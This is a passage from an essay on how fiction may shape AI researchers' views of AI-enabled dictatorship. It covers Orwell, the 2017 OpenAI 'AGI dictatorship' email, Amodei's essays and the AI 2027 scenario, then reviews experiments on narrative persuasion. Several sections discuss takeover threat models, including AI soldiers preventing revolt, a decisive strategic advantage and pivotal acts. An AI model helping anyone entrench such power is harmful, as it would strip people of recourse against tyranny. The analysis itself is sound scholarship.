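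The assumption that dictatorships never end greatly affects how many there will be in the long run. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a democracy has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. If dictatorships never end, only about 13 per cent of democracies will last a century, and eventually there will be none. If a dictatorship has a 4 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year, about a third of countries will be dictatorships in the long run. Orwell invented a regime that lasts for ever, which isn't evidence of how often real dictatorships end.

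Armstrong looked in history for the kind of lasting tyranny Orwell described. Robespierre's own government deposed him, and the Terror lasted less than a year. The worst of Stalinism ended with Stalin, Gorbachev loosened the Soviet regime from within, and most Latin American dictatorships gave way to democracies. Orwell also had a poor record as a forecaster, since he had believed that British democracy would not survive the Second World War in its pre-war form.

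Commenters found weaknesses in this evidence. Stalin and Mao were among the worst rulers in history, so whoever followed them was likely to be milder, whether or not dictatorships tend to improve. Some regimes also got worse with age, as Stalin's did in the 1930s. Armstrong himself listed reasons the future might differ, including better surveillance and the lack of competitors under a world government, the second of which Bostrom had also pointed out. Past dictatorships all had foreign rivals and depended on human soldiers, so they are a poor guide to the regimes AI researchers worry about most.

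Another commenter objected that Orwell had shown how one regime could last, and had never said that all dictatorships would. Somebody replied that he had only *imagined* how it could last. This seems right, and the novel is useful because it helps readers imagine this too. In a banned book that the hero reads, Orwell lists four ways for a ruling group to fall: a foreign power conquers it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented middle group form, or it loses the will to rule. The Party has an answer to each. For example, the world's three superstates are too evenly matched to conquer one another, and the Party watches its own members more closely than it watches the poor.

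Readers can check that mechanism by asking whether real regimes have fallen in a fifth way, and which of the four AI would prevent. AI soldiers and officials might never form a discontented middle group, which is close to the worry in Forethought's report on coups. It is less obvious how AI would keep a ruler from losing the will to rule, as Gorbachev's government arguably did. People can use these questions to see what they would need to find out about the risk of a permanent dictatorship, though the questions don't establish its probability.

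Orwell himself did not expect such a regime to last. Readers who came away from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* believing that tyranny lasts for ever got the idea from a character who is torturing the hero. In an essay on the political theorist James Burnham, published three years before the novel and quoted in an Econlib discussion of it, Orwell wrote that the Russian regime would either become democratic or perish, and that an everlasting slave empire "will not endure, because slavery is no longer a stable basis for human society". Margaret Atwood thought the novel also suggests that the regime ends, because its appendix describes the regime's language in the past tense, though one of Armstrong's commenters thought that might be only a convention.

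### The "AGI dictatorship" email

Fear of concentrated power has affected at least one important decision at an AI laboratory. In September 2017, OpenAI's leaders were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Musk at first wanted more than half the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, with his influence falling to about a quarter once the board had sixteen members.

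On 20 September Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman (the email is reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). They reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he feared Hassabis might create one, a fear they shared. They wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. He had told them he didn't want to control AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while saying that he hated the job. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals.

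Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. The plan for the new company collapsed, and OpenAI remained a non-profit for the time being. The four men were also arguing about shares and job titles, so warning of a potential dictatorship could have helped Sutskever and Brockman negotiate a better deal. But the two admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from raising the issue earlier, and they are unlikely to have invented something so unflattering.

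They don't mention any story in the email. Their evidence is Musk's behaviour over the previous few weeks. Brockman had explained OpenAI's general approach in March 2016, when he told Musk he would answer a journalist's question by saying that many AI agents of about equal ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". That is the old idea of a balance of power, which he could have met in any history of Europe or of the American constitution. People seldom cite novels in business emails, so fiction may still have influenced them. But this email, the clearest case of a laboratory's founders acting on a fear of dictatorship, is not evidence that fiction taught them the fear.

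After almost two years of working towards AGI, Sutskever and Brockman also wrote that they had not seriously considered what success would mean for control of the world, "because it seemed so hubristic". Defenders of fiction could fairly call this the failure of imagination that stories are supposed to prevent. But both men worked in a field full of science-fiction readers, and they only thought about the question because of a dispute over a contract.

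### Fiction in Amodei's essays

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, begins with a scene from the film *Contact*, based on Carl Sagan's novel. An astronomer who may be chosen to meet an alien civilisation says she would ask the aliens how they managed to "survive this technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei writes that his mind keeps going back to this scene, which gave the essay its title. He warns that people are about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not have the institutions to handle it, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

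One of the dangers Amodei discusses is a global totalitarian state that rules through AI. To prevent it, he calls for export controls on advanced chips and legal limits on surveillance. He also names AI companies, including by implication his own, as possible culprits. The scene from *Contact* has little to do with any of this, because the astronomer asks how a species survives, not who should rule it. Amodei took the headings of several other chapters from fiction, including a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the title of Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, but the heading of the chapter on seizing power, "The odious apparatus", comes from Winston Churchill's 1940 speech about Nazi rule.

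Amodei's use of fiction in his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is more doubtful. Near the end, he describes how Gurgeh beats the emperor of Azad at the empire's own game in *The Player of Games*, and he takes this to show that the Culture's values can win even in a society built on ruthless competition. But Gurgeh wins because Banks decided that he would, so this is fictional evidence by Yudkowsky's definition. Amodei also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the novel, quoted in the discussion thread *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024): the Culture's values are "the sum of a million small decisions" that tend to bring people onto the same side. He leaves out the blackmail and the covert plan behind Gurgeh's visit, the part of the story that warns about power.

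In the 2026 essay, Amodei also criticises people who warned about AI in language that recalls religion or science fiction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that any accurate account of powerful AI will sound like science fiction, and that Amodei had opened his own essay with *Contact*. Resembling a film doesn't make an argument worse, but listeners who are reminded of a film may stop listening to the argument, as Yudkowsky had found.

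### *AI 2027* as a deliberate scenario

*From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence* (Dillon, Craig and Tasker, 2026) distinguishes telling stories to persuade people from listening to stories to inform decisions. *AI 2027* was meant to do some of both. It came with supporting forecasts of computing power and AI's abilities, but far more people read the story, including US Vice President J. D. Vance.

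Writing a forecast as a month-by-month story forces the writer to settle details that a graph of computing power leaves out, such as when the Chinese government learns of the growth, who at the company gets the bad news, and who is entitled to stop the project. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They said this made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. A good example is who sits on the committee that decides about Agent-4, a question that bears directly on power concentration and that no one would have reached by extrapolating a trend line.

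Critics think the story hides how uncertain the forecast is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that it requires a long series of events, and that multiplying their probabilities gives a very small number. This is Yudkowsky's complaint about detail. The writers could reply that they never expected every event to occur, and that the story represents many similar futures. But readers see only one of those futures. The story also has to give each event one date, so it can't show the range of dates in the forecast. The writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the crucial advances, but their median estimates were later.

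The writers reached the "race" ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then wrote the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. On the website, the reader chooses between the two endings, as if they were equally likely results of one vote.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised an objection that matters more for beliefs about power. In the story, the leading AI's ability to attack grows enormously while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If other people could use AI to detect new diseases and secure their computers, being ahead would be less of an advantage, and the outcome might not depend so much on one committee. The story therefore assumes something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and a reader absorbed in the plot could easily mistake that assumption for a finding. The writers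 invited people to write rival scenarios and offered prizes for the best. Dillon and Craig would approve, since conflicting scenarios make assumptions like this much easier to notice.

### When a warning becomes a reason to race

People who take the same danger seriously can draw opposite conclusions about what to do. In *When can Fiction Change the World?* (2020), the novelist Timothy Underwood gives two examples from stories about war. Ronald Reagan became more opposed to nuclear weapons after watching *The Day After*, a 1983 television film in which ordinary Americans die in a nuclear war. An 1871 story about a German invasion of Britain promoted military preparation. The Liberal government of the day strongly disliked its message, but twenty years later both parties supported spending to guard against an invasion. Underwood thinks stories may have helped that policy win general support,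 though much else changed in those years, including Germany's strength.

Nobody wins in *The Day After*, whereas the British in the invasion story could have won if they had armed in time. This may be why the film helped the case for disarmament and the invasion story helped the case for an army. Two examples can't establish that, and experiments on whether warnings protect readers address a different question. If the explanation is right, stories in which AI destroys everyone should encourage restraint, and stories in which a tyrant gets AI first should encourage people to hurry. *AI 2027* has elements of both, since everybody loses the race in one ending and the United States prevails in the other.

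OpenAI's founders reasoned in the second way. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if another organisation got there before Google. Fear of misuse also became a reason for secrecy. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that if someone unscrupulous might use OpenAI's published work to build an unsafe AI, it would make sense to share less as AGI came closer. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* applies similar reasoning to countries. It proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI and stop their adversaries from catching up, partly by limiting their access to chips.

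A person who believes that AI could make someone a dictator will conclude "we must build it first" only if they also believe that nobody can stop AI and that their own group would use it better than its rivals. Stories about tyrants don't supply either belief, but many make the second easy to hold because the reader sees events from the side of the people resisting the tyrant. Sutskever and Brockman agreed with Musk about the danger from Hassabis, and then asked what would happen if Musk won instead. Readers are more likely to learn to question their own side in this way from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which the wizard Gandalf refuses the ring because he expects that his own wish to do good would corrupt him.

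## What experiments show about stories changing beliefs

Fiction could have given AI researchers a template or a warning only if reading a story can change what someone believes. Psychologists call this *narrative persuasion*. Since the early 1990s, they have tested for it by giving some people a story and others something else or nothing. Most subjects were students or members of the public, and most of the beliefs tested concerned health, prejudice or general knowledge. The results still give an idea of how much one story changes a reader's beliefs, and whether knowledge or a liking for careful thought prevents that change.

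### How a story might persuade

People who read an editorial know that somebody wants to change their mind, and they often respond by thinking of counter-arguments. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) argues that stories avoid much of this resistance through *transportation*, or absorption in the story. Absorbed readers picture the scenes, feel for the characters and want to know what happens next. They have little attention left for disputing what the story implies, and stopping to dispute it would spoil their enjoyment. The argument draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact* (Gerrig and Rapp, 2004) likewise concludes from experiments that readers must make an effort to reject what they learn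 from stories.

Characters may also persuade readers. Someone who has read hundreds of pages about Harry may take his opinion of the Wizengamot more seriously than a stranger's opinion of parliament.

Readers may also remember a claim but forget that it came from a novel, and then treat it as something they have always known. Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence wouldn't help them, because they wouldn't know it applied.

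These explanations could all be correct, but they lead to different predictions. If absorption matters, distracting readers should weaken a story's effect. If forgetting the source matters, the effect should grow over time, and readers who know a story is invented should resist it more at first.

### Absorption and a murder in a shopping mall

Green and Brock measured absorption with fifteen questions, including whether readers' minds had wandered and whether the story had affected them emotionally. In their first three experiments, 97, 69 and 274 American undergraduates read "Murder at the Mall", a true story from Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. In the story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death in front of her older sister.

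Nuland was explaining how bodies die and didn't argue for any policy, but students who were more absorbed in his story gave answers closer to what it implied. They thought stabbings were more common and the world was less just, and they were somewhat more in favor of restricting psychiatric patients' freedom. Not every difference was statistically reliable in every experiment, but all were reliable when Green and Brock combined the three experiments.

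These experiments measured absorption but did not control it, so students who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this by asking another 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the story. Those earlier beliefs did not predict who became absorbed. The check was small, but it is evidence against this kind of selection effect.

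In the second experiment, students went back through the story and circled "false notes", passages that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The less absorbed half circled 10.5 passages on average, and the more absorbed half 4.1. This fits the idea that absorption makes readers less critical. But repeatedly noticing implausible details also makes it harder to become absorbed, and the experiment was too small to test whether overlooking false notes changed anyone's beliefs.

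The fourth experiment, with 258 students, came closer to testing cause and effect. It used "Two Were Left", a story about a boy and his dog starving on drifting ice. Neither attacks the other, and a pilot rescues them. Some students read the story normally, while others had to look in it for words too difficult for a child of about ten. A comparison group read an unrelated story or none. Everyone then rated statements about loyalty and friendship on a seven-point scale.

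Students who read normally scored 4.86, those who looked for difficult words scored 4.65, and the comparison group scored 4.50, with higher scores meaning closer agreement with the story. Looking for difficult words also lowered absorption, from 64 to 59 on a scale from 15 to 105. This is the best evidence in the four experiments that absorption itself changes beliefs, though the two reading groups' beliefs differed by only a fifth of a point. The students who looked for difficult words also remembered slightly less of the story. The difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant when Green and Brock adjusted for this using a true-or-false test, but it was significant when they used a different measure of comprehension.

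Their evidence about characters is weaker. Absorbed readers liked Katie and her sister more, but in the third experiment this liking helped explain only one belief, that crime doesn't pay.

Green and Brock also told some students that the story was fiction and others that it was fact. In one experiment, they told some that it was a doctor's dream. The label mostly made no difference to absorption or beliefs. Many students in the early experiments misremembered the label, but in the fourth almost everyone remembered it, and fiction still persuaded them as much as fact. Knowing that a book is a novel may therefore do little to stop it from changing a reader's beliefs.

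### False facts in a kidnapping story

Another series of experiments tested whether readers pick up false claims that have little to do with the plot. Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice used a story called "The Kidnapping", in which a radical political group appears to take a student prisoner, but his friends and parents have staged it as a prank. The characters also make claims about the real world, some of them false. For example, a character might say that mental illness is contagious, or that brushing your teeth is bad for your gums.

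In 1997 Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis reported that students became more willing to accept such claims, including blatantly false ones, after reading a story set at another university, but not after reading a version set at their own. The familiar setting may have made them read more critically. If familiar settings generally had this effect, AI researchers might be hard to persuade with stories about AI laboratories.

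Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, ran three exact replications of the experiment. Readers again became more willing to accept what the characters said, but the setting no longer made a difference, so the earlier finding that it could protect readers from persuasion did not replicate.

Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested a more direct defence in *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006). They gave students stories containing factual errors, then a general-knowledge test. Warning students about the errors did not stop them from giving those errors as answers, and neither did simplifying the prose, which should have left them more attention for checking. Students repeated fewer errors when asked to press a key whenever they noticed a mistake, but they still learned some. Readers seem able to check a story's claims if something keeps prompting them to, but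 a general resolution to be sceptical does little.

### What happens after two weeks

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether these effects last. They translated "The Kidnapping" into German, moved it to Heidelberg and added a love story. Their 81 participants, recruited mainly from university classes in Cologne, read one of two versions of the story or an extract from an unrelated novel. Each version contained eight true and eight false claims, and each true claim in one version was replaced by a false one in the other. Half of the participants answered questions about the claims immediately and the other half two weeks later.

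People who read a false claim agreed with the truth less than people who read the unrelated extract, by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately after reading and by 0.61 points two weeks later. Reading a true claim made no significant difference, probably because most people already believed it. Immediately after reading, people were also less sure of their answers where the story had contained a false claim than where it had contained a true one, but this difference had almost disappeared two weeks later.

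Appel and Richter called the growth a *sleeper effect*. They proposed that readers at first discount a claim because they know it comes from fiction, then forget where they read it but remember the claim. They cited Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger, who found that readers could usually tell which facts had come from a story just after reading it, but were worse at this a week later. Appel and Richter did not check whether their own readers had forgotten the source. They suggested reminding people of the story before asking about their beliefs, which should remove the effect if their explanation is right. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that memory for sources cannot by itself explain how people keep fact and fiction apart.

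The explanation also fits awkwardly with the results from Ohio. If calling a story fiction doesn't make readers discount it, there is little discounting to wear off. Perhaps people discount stray facts in a story but not its moral. Appel and Richter (2010) note in *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion* that researchers have found readers persuaded both by a story's central theme and by details outside the main plot.

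The growth is uncertain because the increase for false claims alone, 0.27 points, is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The significant result was that the gap between true and false claims widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points, partly because agreement with the true claims also rose.

Later experiments have not shown that stories' effects generally grow over time. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies that compared the effects of a single story with those of a non-story message, such as a brochure, immediately and again 1 to 180 days later. The story's advantage was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) Absorption in the story helped explain the immediate advantage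 but not the later one.

A story could keep its advantage over a brochure even if the effects of both faded. Oschatz and Marker also estimated that the advantage shrank by 0.002 standard deviations with each extra day. They treated this as close to zero, but over sixty days it would add up to 0.12, most of the original advantage. For stories that were definitely fictional, the later advantage was only 0.08 and not statistically significant. All but two of the studies were about health, and none followed anyone for longer than six months, so they can't show how a novel read at fifteen affects someone's beliefs at thirty.

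### How large the effects are

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined the results of 37 studies with 7,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving a story and holding beliefs that fitted it. In a large experiment where half the people read a story, this means that a randomly chosen reader's belief would be closer to the story than a randomly chosen non-reader's about 60 per cent of the time. If the story had no effect, it would be 50 per cent. The story accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in what people believe.

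The newest large review, Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, covers 77 experimental comparisons and 24,380 people. It includes only films, television, radio and podcasts, and the search for studies ended in 2020, so its conclusions rest on somewhat older experiments than its date suggests. Its estimates are nevertheless close to the earlier ones:

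| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard: correlation | The same, converted to standard deviations | Rahmani and colleagues: standard deviations | Oschatz and Marker: advantage over a non-story message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.15 (measured later) |

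The first three columns compare people who received a story with people who received no relevant message, while the last compares a story with another way of making the same point. The behaviour figures are the least certain because Braddock and Dillard had only five such studies, with 978 participants.

In AI safety, people can usually find an essay that makes the same argument as a story, so it matters whether stories work better than equivalent non-story messages. Rahmani and colleagues also examined this, and found no significant advantage for stories in the 14 comparisons available. In one of the experiments they cite, 627 people online watched either clips from *Contagion*, the film that impressed Matt Hancock, or an ordinary informational message about influenza. The clips informed and persuaded people less than the message did.

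Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, concluded that statistics are better suited to changing beliefs and attitudes, while stories are better suited to changing what people intend to do. If so, a novel would be less likely to convince readers that AI will give its makers a decisive strategic advantage than to make readers who already believe this want to join the race.

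A story may still have more influence than an essay because more people finish it. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract large and varied audiences. The experiments can't measure this because the researchers give every participant the material. HPMOR had readers who would never have opened an essay on probability theory, and some of them went on to read Yudkowsky's essays.

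The evidence is less clear on whether print works as well as film. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, combined 25 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.063 between narrative and persuasion. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. Oschatz and Marker found a larger immediate advantage for print than for film and audio, 0.23 against 0.08, though the difference could have been due to chance. Neither review shows whether novels, which take many hours to read, work as well as film.

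Published results can exaggerate an effect if journals reject studies that find nothing. Rahmani and colleagues searched dissertations as well as journals and found little sign of this. Oschatz and Marker also tested for this bias and found none, though they advised caution because experts disagree about how to test for it. Rahmani and colleagues found larger effects in laboratories and online than in everyday settings, and Oschatz and Marker found a similar gap in effects measured after a delay (0.36 in the laboratory and 0.11 in the field). Stories may therefore affect people less at home, where they have other books and opinions around them, than in a laboratory.

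### Would AI researchers be harder to persuade?

The closest evidence on whether people who argue for a living resist stories comes from studies of *need for cognition*, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. High scorers are usually better than low scorers at telling strong arguments from weak ones, but they have not been better at resisting stories. In Green and Brock's second and third experiments, stories persuaded high scorers as much as low scorers, and in the second, both groups circled about as many false notes. Appel and Richter found that high scorers agreed more strongly with true claims they had read in the story but were no better at resisting false ones.

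Few undergraduates, even those who enjoy thinking, have spent years training to find mistakes. But knowing the subject doesn't reliably protect readers from being persuaded by a story. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green (2004) gave 152 undergraduates a story about a gay man at a reunion of his college fraternity. Students who already knew something about its themes became more absorbed than the others, and the story persuaded both groups. By analogy, an AI researcher might find *AI 2027* more gripping than a layperson would because the laboratory details are familiar.

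In *Creating Illusions of Knowledge* (2013), Fazio and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and, two weeks later, gave them stories that contained factual errors. On a final test, people repeated some of the errors, even on questions they had originally answered correctly and with great confidence.

Expertise helps people notice errors somewhat. In *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion* (2017), Allison Cantor and Marsh gave graduate students in biology and history questions built on false assumptions, such as one about the American state where the forty-niners searched for oil (they were looking for gold). The students noticed more of the errors in their own subject than in the other, but still missed some. Because the study used single questions rather than stories, it shows that experts overlook mistakes but doesn't show that novels persuade them.

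Unlike all of these facts, questions about power have no agreed answer. A researcher can't look up whether one laboratory should control AGI, so a mistaken idea in a story is harder to recognise. But researchers have argued about that question for years, while hardly anybody argues about whether tooth-brushing is good for the gums. Someone who absorbed an idea about lone heroes from a novel and then spent ten years on LessWrong would have met many objections to it, but also many people who had read the same novel.

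The theory of absorption also doesn't fit all of the fiction popular in AI safety. According to the theory, readers get carried along without stopping to analyse. But Yudkowsky encouraged analysis with HPMOR's "final exam" and its debates about dictatorship, and readers who argued about those scenes online were scrutinising the story much as absorption is supposed to prevent. They could still criticise Quirrell's plan while taking for granted that a gifted few decide wars.

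Readers are also probably more likely to forget the source of such background assumptions than the source of the novel's famous ideas. People who talk about "heroic responsibility" are unlikely to forget that it comes from HPMOR. But readers who expect ministers to be fools, or one decision to settle a crisis, have no label to remind them that they learned this from fiction. Researchers could test this by asking people who have and haven't read HPMOR how often small groups have decided real wars, and then how they know.

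The amount of reading differs too. HPMOR has more than 600,000 words, about a hundred times as many as "The Kidnapping", and some fans have read it several times. Students also find good stories more absorbing. In Green and Brock's tests, a classic short story and the bestseller extract scored in the seventies for absorption, while "The Kidnapping" scored 60. A favourite novel may therefore have a much larger effect than the stories in the experiments did. But the effect need not grow in proportion to length, and no experimenter has randomly assigned teenagers to reread a long novel and then followed them into a career.

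Even an effect of the usual size could matter if nearly everyone in a small field had read the same book. Suppose 20 per cent of its members favour a single AGI project, and a novel makes everyone's attitude to the idea more favourable by 0.3 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, support would rise to about 29 per cent. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would raise it to about 23 per cent. The larger rise would be noticeable, but a selection effect could produce one just as big.

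All of this assumes that attitudes to power change about as easily as attitudes to cancer screening. Of the 63 comparisons that Rahmani and colleagues made between stories and no relevant message, 28 were about health and 22 were about prejudice against groups such as migrants or people with HIV. Stories worked especially well against prejudice, perhaps more because people got to know a sympathetic character than because of any argument. *Our House of Cards*, a conference paper on fiction and political beliefs, argued that very little of this research dealt with the beliefs that political scientists care about, and that nearly all of it measured short-term effects.

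## Whether stories change views on force and rule

Some experiments measure political beliefs, and a few of them cover the use of force. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) examined whether dystopian fiction makes Americans more willing to accept political violence. The study used two series about teenagers who defy oppressive governments. In Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games*, a wealthy capital forces poor districts to send children to fight to the death on television, and a girl named Katniss becomes the symbol of a revolt. In Veronica Roth's *Divergent*, everyone must belong to one of five factions, and the heroine, Tris, is in danger because she fits more than one.

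### Three experiments on justified violence

In April 2015 Jones and Paris recruited 272 adults through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They assigned each person at random to *The Hunger Games*, *Divergent* or no story. People in the story groups read about 1,700 words from the start of the novel, then watched 16 to 18 minutes of scenes from the films. In the *Hunger Games* scenes, a policeman whips Katniss's friend, the government bombs a hospital and rebels bomb a dam. In the *Divergent* scenes, Tris fights an official who is about to use mind control to carry out a mass killing.

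Everyone then rated how justifiable five actions are "if a government is perceived as unjust": civil disobedience, property damage, cyber-attacks, violent protest and armed rebellion. They used a slider from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable").

For armed rebellion, the average answer was 13 in the group without a story, 22 after *The Hunger Games* and 24 after *Divergent*. Neither story significantly changed views of civil disobedience, which averaged 68 without a story. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Jones and Paris summarise the increase in support for violent action as about eight percentage points. This figure is the shift in the average answer along the slider, not an increase in the share of people who favour rebellion. The average stayed much closer to "never" than to "always".

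Jones and Paris ran a second experiment, with 408 students from 28 colleges, to test whether watching any kind of violence would produce the same increase. Some students saw the *Hunger Games* material, some saw nothing, and some saw scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films in which cars crash, a tanker explodes and two men fight. The *Fast and Furious* scenes had nearly as many minutes of violence as the *Hunger Games* ones but no politics. *The Hunger Games* again increased acceptance of political violence, and *Fast and Furious* had no significant effect.

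This makes it less likely that violent images alone explain the result. But the *Fast and Furious* group had nothing to read and watched for under six minutes, while the other group watched for nearly eighteen. Jones and Paris also compare each group with the students who saw nothing, which is weaker evidence than comparing the two film groups directly.

A third experiment, with 293 students at one university, compared *The Hunger Games* with news about violent protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014. The table gives average answers on the slider from all three experiments.

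| Comparison | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| Adults: *The Hunger Games* / no story | 20 / 12 | 22 / 13 |
| Adults: *Divergent* / no story | 18 / 12 | 24 / 13 |
| Students at 28 colleges: *The Hunger Games* / no story | 31 / 24 | 31 / 22 |
| Students at one university: *The Hunger Games* / no story | 30 / 25 (not significant) | 29 / 24 (not significant) |
| Students at one university: *The Hunger Games* / Thai news | 30 / 23 | 29 / 23 (not significant) |
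| All three experiments: *The Hunger Games* / no story | 27 / 21 | 27 / 20 |

The third experiment is less convincing than the other two, because the difference between *The Hunger Games* and no story could have been due to chance. Jones and Paris also tested only for an increase, which makes an increase easier to call significant. They left out anyone who skipped any of the five questions, about 15 per cent of the people in the main comparison. Even so, the combined result for armed rebellion would pass a stricter test.

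Jones and Paris concluded from the Thai comparison that fiction can be more powerful than real news. But the two articles students read explained that voters had elected the Thai government, that the rural poor supported it, and that many of the protesters came from Bangkok's middle class and elite, so a student could reasonably have sided with the government. Hardly anyone sides with the Capitol in *The Hunger Games*, so students may have responded to the obvious villain rather than to the story being fictional. A fairer comparison would have used news about a revolt against a dictator.

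It also seems unlikely that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since only two of 973 correctly guessed what Jones and Paris expected to find.

### Trust, debate and whether violence works

Jones and Paris found no significant effect of *The Hunger Games* on trust in politicians, although critics often worry that dark fiction makes people cynical about politics. They asked participants whether politicians generally have good intentions, tell the truth and can be trusted to do what is right. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust averaged 39 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without a story. With about 650 people in the comparison, the experiments would probably have detected a large fall in trust.

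This matters for the argument for pivotal acts, which depends on governments failing to stop dangerous AI projects in time. Stories about wicked governments might make that premise seem more plausible if they made people lose trust in real governments. These experiments don't support that idea, but they don't rule it out, because someone can think politicians are honest and still expect them to be too slow.

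*The Hunger Games* slightly increased support for open debate, from 77 to 81 in the combined results. This was measured with two statements, one of which was "You can't have a democracy without political opposition." Answers to the two statements were only weakly correlated, and no single experiment found a significant difference. Still, although the same material made people more tolerant of rebellion, it seems, if anything, to have reduced their tolerance for rulers who allow no opposition.

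In the third experiment, students also rated how effective different actions are against injustice. Students in the *Hunger Games* group rated violent action as more effective than those who had followed the Thai protests did, but their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of students given no story. The story may therefore have affected what students thought was permissible more than what they thought would succeed.

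Participants gave all of these answers right after watching the clips, so they don't show how long the change lasts. People who already knew *The Hunger Games* before taking part accepted violent action more than others did, by about six points after adjustment for age and sex. The series could have had a lasting effect on them, or it could attract people who already think this way.

### How large the effect probably is

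The combined increase in support for armed rebellion was about 0.3 standard deviations, based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors. That is close to the average effect of stories on attitudes in general, but much larger than the average effect in research on political extremism.

*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) reviewed 53 studies of media and radicalisation. Only four were experiments. In these, a single exposure to material that might radicalise people increased support for political violence, or willingness to use it, by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. Plausible values ranged from a decrease of 0.03 to an increase of 0.19, so the true average could be zero. For people with aggressive personalities, the estimate was 0.13.

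People who saw radical content online were more likely to hold radical views (a correlation of 0.24), but many of them will have gone looking for it. Total television viewing was almost unrelated to radicalisation.

Wolfowicz and colleagues judged most of this research to be of low quality, and it covers much more than novels and films. Supporting violence for a cause is also different from believing that rebellion against an unjust government can be justified, as many peaceful people do. But the Wolfowicz estimate is still a reason to suspect that *The Hunger Games* is unusually effective, or that Jones and Paris asked a question on which people easily change their answers.

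### Reading *The Hunger Games* at school

Few experiments have had people read whole novels. In *May the odds be ever in your favor* (2020), Vezzali and colleagues had Italian secondary-school pupils read all three *Hunger Games* books over a school year. They measured the pupils' willingness to take peaceful action on behalf of immigrants, such as signing a petition or joining a demonstration.

The pupils read the books, and once a month for six months researchers met each class for an hour to discuss selected passages. They talked about inequality in the books and in Italy, what makes a revolution feasible, and what is morally permissible in one. The comparison group had no meetings, and the researchers kept only those members who had already read some of the books or seen some of the films. The experiment therefore compared guided reading with ordinary familiarity with the story, and can't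 isolate the effect of the novels.

Among the 89 pupils in the final analysis, the course had no significant overall effect on anger about inequality or willingness to act. Dolan (2020), in *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action*, reported that the readers tended to become angrier and more willing to act, but the figures don't support this for the group as a whole. The course was linked to greater anger only among pupils who scored high on *social dominance orientation*, a measure of how much someone wants some groups in society to rank above others. Angrier pupils were in turn more willing to act.

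Vezzali and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in a survey of 162 white adults in the United States and Britain. People who had read more of the books were angrier about inequality only if they scored *low* on social dominance. The researchers suggested that people who like hierarchy treat the books as just entertainment unless somebody points out the parallels with real life. That is plausible, but chance could also produce such a reversal in samples this small. The school experiment was smaller than it looks, because the researchers assigned whole classes to the course, and only ten took part.

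### *Harry Potter* readers and Donald Trump

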